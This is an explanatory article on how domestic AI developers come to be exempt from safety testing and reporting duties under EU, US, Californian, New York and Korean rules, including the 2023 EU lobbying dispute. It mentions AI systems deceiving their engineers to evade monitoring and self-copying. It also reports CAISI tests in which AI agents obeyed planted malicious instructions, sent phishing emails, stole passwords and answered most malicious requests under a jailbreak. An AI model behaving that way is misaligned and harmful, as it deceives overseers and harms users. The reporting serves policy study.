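# Exemptions of domestic AI developers from safety evaluation and reporting rules

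## What the duties are and how a developer comes to be exempt

Some governments require or ask companies that build the most capable AI models to test them for dangers and report what they find. A domestic developer is a company that builds AI models and has its headquarters in the jurisdiction whose rules are at issue, so OpenAI is a domestic developer in the United States and a foreign one in the European Union. An exemption of domestic developers is any arrangement that leaves some or all of them outside those testing and reporting duties. Such an exemption usually results from a technical detail, such as the model size at which a law applies or the date on which a duty begins. Lawmakers seldom write it explicitly in terms of nationality.

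The models in question are general-purpose. They learn from broad data and can write, program and answer questions in many fields. Those at or near the highest capability of their time are called frontier models.

### Evaluation and reporting

An evaluation obligation is a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or failures, or to let an outside body test it. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes one for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to do damage across the whole European market. The text, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* page, requires developers to evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. In adversarial testing, people play the attacker: they might spend weeks trying to get a new model to help them break into a computer network, rewording each request that fails,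 and then record what worked so that the developer can close the gap. The results go into the model's technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 53* text lets the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, request that documentation.

California takes a looser approach. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prescribes no particular test. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it looks for catastrophic capabilities and its approach to using outside assessors, and must then comply with that framework. A developer can therefore limit its testing duty by promising only modest testing.

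A reporting obligation is a duty to tell an authority about a model, its test results or its safety incidents. In California, for example, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services after discovering that one of its frontier models has deceived its engineers to get around their monitoring. This applies if the deception happened outside any test built to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the 24-hour rule and shortens the 15 days to 72 hours. Large developers in California must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every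 three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

Governments want some of this before a model's release because they may be able to do little afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) observes that until recently governments learned of a new frontier model when the company announced it or chose to tell them earlier, and that their evidence of risk was either harm that had already happened or speculation. Early access also leaves time to fix some weaknesses before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026, invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days with a model before other "trusted partners" receive it. Those partners then get the model before the public does, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical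 infrastructure.

California requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the report need not come out before the model does. Incident reports cover harms that occur after deployment. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) support them in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm and that some harms will only show up in use.

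### Compute thresholds and open-weight models

Most of the exemptions depend on how much computation went into training a model and whether the developer lets the public download it.

Regulators count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which duties apply. Governments use compute as a stand-in for capability, although Belfield concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct. They do so because a company has to plan its computing budget before training, whereas people often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release. A compute threshold also puts the burden on the few companies that can afford training runs above it, for whom compliance is a small fraction of the cost of development.

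The choice of compute threshold greatly affects which models are covered. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York start at 10^26. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but below the other two, even though the model's dangers are the same in all three places.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. They also added a revenue threshold, so only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, have to publish the framework and provide the risk summaries. A company above the compute threshold but with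 less revenue still has to report incidents and publish a short description of each model. New York first defined large developers by compute and then switched to revenue, which narrowed the group, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The June 2026 executive order covers models based on their capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones are "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Hacking ability is a closer measure of the danger than a FLOP count, but a developer cannot look up the threshold and has to ask the government whether its model exceeds it.

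An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all released such models. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through an app or a paid connection. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) explains that banks and retailers like open weights because they can host the model privately and adapt it. Because anyone can download and adapt an open model, its developer can hardly recall it if it proves dangerous, and users can strip out its safeguards. Openness is among the most common grounds for exemption, even though these risks seem a strong reason to test open models before release, perhaps a stronger one than for closed models.

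### Five routes to exemption

A formal exemption is an exception written into the rule. A de facto exemption occurs when the rule exists but binds no domestic developer, or when nobody enforces it against one. These two types cover five routes to exemption.

1. An exception in the text. The EU's AI Act frees providers of open-source models from two documentation duties.
2. A threshold above the domestic models. When South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for its safety duties, The Korea Herald reported.
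3. A postponed start date. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts, but the law takes effect only on January 1, 2027.
4. Non-enforcement. South Korea coupled its law with a grace period of at least a year, in which officials carry out no investigations and impose no sanctions.
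5. Preemption, the displacement of state or local law by law from a higher level. California's act overrides any rule that a city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Preemption removes a duty only if the higher law does not replace it. California replaced possible city rules with a state rule. The effect of President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 is less clear. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but it does not itself cancel any state law. If the challenges succeeded and no federal duty replaced the state ones, developers would have fewer duties than before.

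The European exception is narrow. It relieves open-source providers of keeping technical documentation for the authorities and of supplying information to companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it exempts no one from the evaluation obligation in Article 55.

These exemptions also differ in how they end. An exception written into the law lasts until the legislature amends it. A fixed threshold exempts fewer domestic companies as they train larger models, unless the government raises it, and Belfield says compute thresholds are meant to be raised. An exemption based on a delayed start date ends automatically on that date, though lawmakers can postpone it again. A grace period is the easiest to extend, and Korean officials said from the outset that they might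 extend theirs, depending on international standards and market conditions.

### Favouring home firms, or merely sparing them

A list of exempt domestic companies does not prove that a government favours its own, because a neutral rule may happen to leave them out. Two questions help to distinguish favouritism from a neutral exemption. Would the same model face the duty if a foreign company had built it? Would it face the duty if it lacked the exempting feature? If the answer to the first is yes, the exemption depends on the company's origin and the rule favours domestic firms. If only the answer to the second is yes, the rule exempts a type of model, whoever builds it. If both answers are no, there is no exemption to explain, because the rule never covered the model.

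American policy on open-weight models shows why the distinction matters, because the exemption depends on whether a model's weights are open rather than on the developer's nationality. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report of August 4, described new federal guidelines that exempt U.S. companies' open models from testing. Officials told the industry that Chinese open-weight models would go untested as well, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A state-of-the-art American model with closed weights does fall under the guidelines.

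New York's law gives the opposite result. It does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in New York State when they do academic research on AI, or to Empire AI, a consortium of the state's research institutions. A New Jersey university that trained the same model and ran it in New York would face the duties, so this is a true home-based exemption. It probably frees hardly any developers, since Belfield judged that no academic group could raise the money for a frontier training run.

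Thresholds are harder to judge. A country's leading developer might have trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP while its foreign rivals have reached 3 × 10^26. If parliament sets the threshold at 10^26, the rule is neutral in form, because a foreign model of the smaller size would also be exempt, but in practice it binds only foreign developers. The two questions reveal this effect but not the motive. Judging the motive requires the drafting history, including who asked for the number and whether anyone tied it to a level of danger. Non-enforcement is similarly hard to judge, because it depends on how an authority behaves over several years. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's powers to inspect models and fine their providers, in effect since August 2, 2026, apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters. Regulators could still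 use those powers unevenly.

Some rules do the reverse and bind only domestic firms. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required American companies to notify the government of frontier training runs and large data centres. Similarly, by Ramkumar's account, the government asks only the makers of closed U.S. models to submit them under the 2026 framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the framework as built on voluntary cooperation with developers and not meant for laboratories in adversarial nations. The likely reason is that a government can put pressure on companies within its reach far more easily than on a start-up in Beijing. As a result, a closed American model may go through a review that an equally capable Chinese one does not.

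No rule in the EU's articles on general-purpose models, or in the definitions and duties of the California and New York laws, explicitly exempts developers because of their nationality. New York's clause on its own universities comes closest. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) describes one EU duty that depends on location: only providers established outside the European Economic Area must appoint a representative inside it. This duty is administrative and involves no testing. South Korea's safety duties depend on technical indicators. The American framework is harder to check because the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). These are only five regimes, and statutes in other countries may contain a nationality clause.

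### The main regimes in December 2026

The American entry in the table needs some qualification. By its own terms, the June order does not authorize mandatory licensing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework covered only closed models, and later that month PYMNTS relayed a report that officials were preparing to add open models once they reached the frontier. The framework is officially voluntary, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only", and executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky. Separately, large American developers signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits on September 29. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.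 On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Regime | Whom it covers | Threshold | Mandatory? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever they are based | None for basic documentation; systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, for evaluation and incident reports | Yes, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 | European Commission; Stan |
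| US federal (June 2026 order) | Makers of closed frontier models, as reported in August 2026 | Classified benchmark of hacking ability | No | White House; Axios |
| California (SB 53) | Frontier developers; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | California Legislature |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Frontier developers whose models are built, deployed or operating in the state; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Above 10^26 FLOP | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
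| South Korea (AI law) | Developers of "high-performance" AI, Korean or foreign | Training compute and other technical indicators; no model qualified in January 2026 | Yes, but without sanctions for at least the first year | The Korea Herald |

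## France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for foundation models, 2023–2024

The European Union settled on its 10^25 FLOP threshold in December 2023, after a dispute over whether the AI Act should bind developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead. They said that heavy rules would hold back European companies, mainly Mistral AI, a start-up founded in Paris in April 2023, and Aleph Alpha, a German start-up.

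The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both agree to a law like the AI Act. Each adopts its own position on the European Commission's proposal, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, according to their risk. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme well because the model behind it could be used for many different purposes.

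### Parliament's proposal and the walkout

Parliament responded by adding duties for "foundation models", the usual name at the time for general-purpose models. It adopted its position on June 14, 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary.

The amendments, which the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's official journal, required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before releasing a model. Developers also had to examine their training data for bias, test the model extensively during development, register it in an EU database and keep the technical documentation for ten years. Evaluation with independent experts was listed as one suitable method of testing. The duties had no size threshold and expressly covered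 open-source models, so Mistral, then less than seven weeks old, would have had to run the same tests as OpenAI.

That autumn Spain, which chaired the Council and negotiated for the governments, worked on a graduated scheme with stricter rules for more powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported initial progress. At a technical meeting on November 10, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked to drop the proposed approach, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's negotiators left the room together because Spain no longer had a clear mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, put the law's chances at the time at "maybe 0% or 10%" in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

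### The joint paper of November 18

On November 18, 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a "non-paper", an informal statement of position, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems rather than in the technology. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

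The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and limits. The governments suggested that it might include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming (adversarial testing). A governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied them. Companies could report a developer's breaches to that body, which would publish suspected violations.

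Developers would face no sanctions at first. Sanctions could follow an observation period, but only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and left the reported breaches uncorrected, and only after officials had analysed the failures and assessed the impact of a sanctions system. The proposal required developers to report on their models but required hardly any evaluation, since red-teaming appeared only as an example of what a model card could cover.

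The three governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", even though stricter rules for the largest models alone would have spared Mistral and Aleph Alpha. *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Euronews, gives their reason: customers might trust small European providers less if those providers followed weaker rules. Reuters attributed the idea of binding only the major providers to Parliament's June discussions, but the text Parliament adopted that month makes no such distinction. The main German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, had also written to the negotiators against two tiers, as Table.Media reported on November 17. The governments therefore wanted light rules for everyone, including OpenAI and Google, rather than an exemption for their own companies.

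A Parliament official said in Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023), "This is a declaration of war." Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three countries not to give in to the industry's claim that regulation would curb innovation, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). In Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, had already mentioned a possible solution that he did not want, which was to take foundation models out of the text and leave them to a future AI board and later implementing rules.

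Taylor Wessing writes that the Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Another meeting on November 27 ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The decisive trilogue began on December 6. By the next day, media were reporting a deal on foundation models while the talks continued, according to a Science Media Center (2023) press briefing. In the last hours, the negotiators argued mainly about police use of AI. They reached a final agreement after about 36 hours of talks.

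### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cédric O

The most detailed account of the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. It says the two start-ups made the decisive difference. Mistral had 22 employees, yet its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, a little over two months after the company was founded. President Macron also invited the company to dinner at the Élysée. Stanislas Polu, whose start-up Dust also attended, later wrote that he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next.

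Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 with O in charge of EU relations. O also helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

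Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts this with O's position in 2022, when he was in office and called for more regulation even if that meant a different framework from America's. The group also reports that the French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, and that French senators criticised the conflict of interest.

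O testified under oath on May 13, 2026, to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he insisted that his positions had not changed at all. He said the provisions he objected to had entered the text only in September 2023, more than a year after he left government. Parliament had already adopted rules on foundation models in June, so the date is wrong for those, but it may be right for rules based on computing power, since Parliament's amendments set no compute threshold. The charge that he simply reversed his position is not entirely fair. He told the inquiry that he still supported strict rules for risky uses and regretted their delay, even though his new company, which sells AI products for children's education, would have to comply with them.

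Aleph Alpha lobbied the German government. Corporate Europe Observatory counts 12 meetings between the company and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. The company's lobbying papers urged the government to regulate applications but not models, which became Germany's position. The Bundestag's lobby register entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists only €30,001 to €40,000 in declared lobbying spending for 2023 and the equivalent of 0.35 full-time staff. Spending can hardly explain the company's access, which probably came from its being one of very few German companies that trained large models.

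The start-ups' influence is harder to establish. France and Germany cited companies like Mistral in the negotiations, but American companies had been lobbying against the same rules for months, and the industry federations agreed with them. German ministers also had an interest of their own. An internal economy ministry memo from April 2023, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the media attention.

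### The companies' case

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, objected in November 2023 to regulating "an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared foundation models to the programming language C, arguing that governments respond to malware written in C by banning malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating the language.

O made much the same argument to the inquiry, saying that no law regulates hammers but it is illegal to hit someone with one. He objected that a compute threshold treats a weather service studying clouds like a company that makes products for children. He would have accepted very strong duties for developers in risky fields, or for those with so many users that the market depends on them, as the EU already does with large online platforms. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that a hammer does not decide where it strikes,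 and that computing power determines what a developer is able to do.

The analogies are weakest where the model itself supplies the dangerous skill. Unlike a C compiler, a capable model might give a novice a plan for breaking into a network, and its developer is in the best position to find that out before release. But O is right that training compute doesn't indicate how a model will be used. Testing a powerful model for help with cyberattacks is a waste of money if it only ever predicts the weather.

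The companies' other argument was cost. Lawyers and compliance staff cost about the same whether a company is large or small, so, as Mensch put it in Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*, "regulation favours the big players". O conceded that the Act was no problem for Mistral, which had raised a great deal of money, but he worried about smaller companies. This is a good argument against Parliament's version, which applied the full duties to everyone, but a much weaker one against a high threshold, which small companies do not reach, although O expects powerful models to become easier to train. O also told the inquiry that a developer above the threshold must request authorisation, but the Act requires only notification.

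### What the Act requires

The final text has two levels of duty for general-purpose models.

A European start-up that trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP has only the basic duties of Article 53, which do not include safety testing. It is exempt from the two documentation duties among them if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information on the architecture and usage.

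Its next model takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, enough to be presumed to pose systemic risk under Article 51. Under Article 52, the start-up must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the deadline can fall before training ends. The start-up may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its benchmark results and number of business users.

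Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The open-source exemption no longer applies to such a model. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes the exemption as "voided" above the capability threshold.

The law kept a smaller role for the codes the three governments had proposed. A developer can follow a code of practice to show that it complies, but the law sets the duties, and the Commission can fine developers that break them.

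| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Every foundation model | No set requirement; results could go in the model card | Models with systemic risk only |
| Open-source models | Same duties as others | No separate rule | Relief from two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk |
| Telling the authorities | Registration of every model | Model card for every model | Notification above 10^25 FLOP; documentation on request |

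Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model in the world above the threshold. Any such count rests on estimates, because companies seldom publish their training compute. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were below the threshold, and both were content with the final Act. Mistral's Mensch told Le Monde that it was "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's Andrulis spoke of "significant improvements on the finish line". A year later, Mensch still thought that the Act might have been premature but considered Europe's fragmented market a bigger problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*).

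### The Microsoft partnership

In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft invested €15 million and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, Mistral's models would be trained and distributed on Microsoft's servers. The timing was awkward for Mistral, which had based its arguments on European sovereignty. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, and the Commission said it would look at the deal under competition law.

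Mistral's partnership talks with Microsoft overlapped with its lobbying on the EU AI Act. In *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in June that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the partnership had taken "some months of work", a period that includes part of Mistral's campaign. People involved in the negotiations had also noticed that the big American companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making their case.

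None of this proves that Microsoft directed Mistral. The start-up had its own reasons to oppose Parliament's text, and €15 million was small for a company that, by O's account, had already raised several hundred million. If Mistral was acting for Microsoft, it only partly succeeded, because the Act's heaviest duties fell on GPT-4, the flagship model of Microsoft's main AI partner.

Mensch answers the broader charge, that a European champion should not depend on a large American company, by saying that such independence does not exist. He testified under oath on May 12, 2026, that Europe obviously could not compete in AI without depending on suppliers from elsewhere (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He takes sovereignty to mean having leverage over those suppliers by making and exporting some of the technology oneself. This position is coherent and consistent with a Microsoft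 deal, but it is more modest than what a minister would have expected in 2023 from the open letter's talk of technological sovereignty.

### An exemption for European companies?

The threshold is formally neutral, since the evaluation obligation covers any model above 10^25 FLOP, whether European or American. But no European developer, including Mistral, had a model above the threshold when the negotiators set it, so European developers were exempt in practice. If GPT-4 was in fact the only model above it, the obligation would have applied only to OpenAI, and Meta and Google benefited as much as Mistral did.

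The drafting history does not suggest that anyone set the 10^25 threshold to benefit Mistral. France, Germany and Italy had opposed the tiers that ended up sparing their companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which was looking for evidence of regulatory capture, does not report that either start-up asked for the threshold.

The lobbying seems to have succeeded for models below the threshold. Parliament had wanted to require risk reduction, testing and registration for every foundation model, but the final Act requires only paperwork from most developers. Mistral's later success is therefore weak evidence about whether Parliament's version would have hurt it. Chatelain did not address this when she told O she was glad the Act had not held the company back. O replied that Mistral predates the Act, and that one should ask whether anybody could have founded it afterwards. Lighter duties did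 not save Mistral's rivals. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) reported that by January 2025 well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models.

The relief was also temporary by design. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, so which developers exceeded the threshold in December 2023 affected the politics of the deal but no one's compliance. Mistral's later models, up to Mistral Large 4, have to be measured against the same 10^25 threshold.

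## The United States imposes reporting, repeals it and contests state laws, 2023–2025

President Joe Biden imposed a reporting obligation on American AI developers with Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three weeks before France, Germany and Italy circulated their paper against binding rules. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, the federal government has mostly tested American models by agreement with their developers, while the White House and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from imposing their own requirements.

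### Executive Order 14110

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. These include the power to demand information from companies. The Commerce Department justified using the Act by arguing that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know who could develop the most powerful models and how reliable those models were.

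The order required companies to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests (Federal Register, 2023). Until federal guidance on testing existed, the reports had to include any results on whether the model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, help to influence events, or copy itself.

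The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and New York later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster at that minimum, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of the theoretical speed, so one would take about a month. Officials would therefore have known from the cluster reports who was able to train a covered model before anyone started.

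The order did not require companies to run any of these tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quotes the White House adviser Ben Buchanan as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The reporting duty could not provide that assurance, because it gave officials no power to hold back a model and, in January 2024, there was still no common standard for the tests.

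Little is public about the reports. On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In October, its *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirmed that developers had reported red-team results, training plans and computing clusters, but it named no company and gave no findings. The Defense Production Act generally keeps such information confidential.

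In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that the minimum compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Many of the early reports therefore probably concerned plans and data centres rather than finished models. The rule would have required each company to report quarterly on any covered activity planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days.

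Commerce estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 companies had reported, each would have spent about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time. If only five had reported, each would have spent 1,000 hours, which is still very little for a business that can afford such a training run.

The proposed rule covered "U.S. persons", including American companies' foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese developer training a model on its own servers in Beijing would not have had to report anything. If it rented American servers instead, the cloud provider would have had to report the customer's identity and the training run, under separate regulations that Biden told Commerce to propose. The U.S. government would then have learned that the model existed, but not its safety test results, which an American company with an identical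 model would have had to report.

### The repeal and its reasons

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation was part of a general order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which targeted "inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" across the government.

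Three days later, a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave reasons specific to AI. It called the earlier policies barriers to innovation and made American "global AI dominance" the goal. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), objected to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and to government control over AI development.

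The second order also required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to grant "all available exemptions" until they could do so. The instruction did not mention nationality, but the relief went to American companies because they had owed the reports. Commerce never finalised the quarterly reporting rule.

Neither the second order nor the fact sheet estimates what reporting cost or identifies a project that it delayed. The complaint about burden is hard to accept given Commerce's figure of 5,000 hours, although that figure leaves out the risk of leaking information the department called "extremely sensitive". The complaint about government control is also overstated, because no developer needed permission to train or release a model.

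The better objection is the legal one. Republicans and the industry saw the use of the Defense Production Act as an overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Someone who thinks the government should receive test results could still doubt that a president should use a defence-production law to demand them from makers of commercial software. Congress could have settled the matter by passing a reporting law, but Axios found in July 2026 that it had still passed no comprehensive AI safety legislation. By then the administration was building a voluntary review under a June 2026 order whose tasks partly resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

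### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

One part of Biden's policy survived. The AI Safety Institute, set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after the 2023 order, had signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They were voluntary, so they did not depend on the reporting obligation.

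In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said that "censorship and regulations" would no longer limit innovators in the name of national security. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess "adversary AI systems", checking for possible backdoors, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

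That last task puts the evaluator in an awkward position, because it tests American companies' models for dangers while also representing those companies' interests against foreign regulators, including any who might ask for the test results.

Testing nevertheless continued. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been renegotiated and were still in effect. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

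### Public tests of Chinese models

CAISI treats Chinese models differently because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. In the first, published on September 30, 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were built privately with universities and other agencies.

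NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the largest capability gap in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In one security test, AI agents came across malicious instructions while doing a job for a user. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey them than agents based on American frontier models, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

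For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, CAISI (2026) explains how it turns many test scores into one measure of capability. The method comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and estimates both from who solved what. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success, and it weights five subject areas equally in the score. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI placed DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier, but the lag was about two months on the benchmarks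 that DeepSeek itself chose.

The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 varies widely by test, which a single number does not show. The two models were almost equal on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, where DeepSeek scored 96% or 97% on each and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On CAISI's unpublished software test, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

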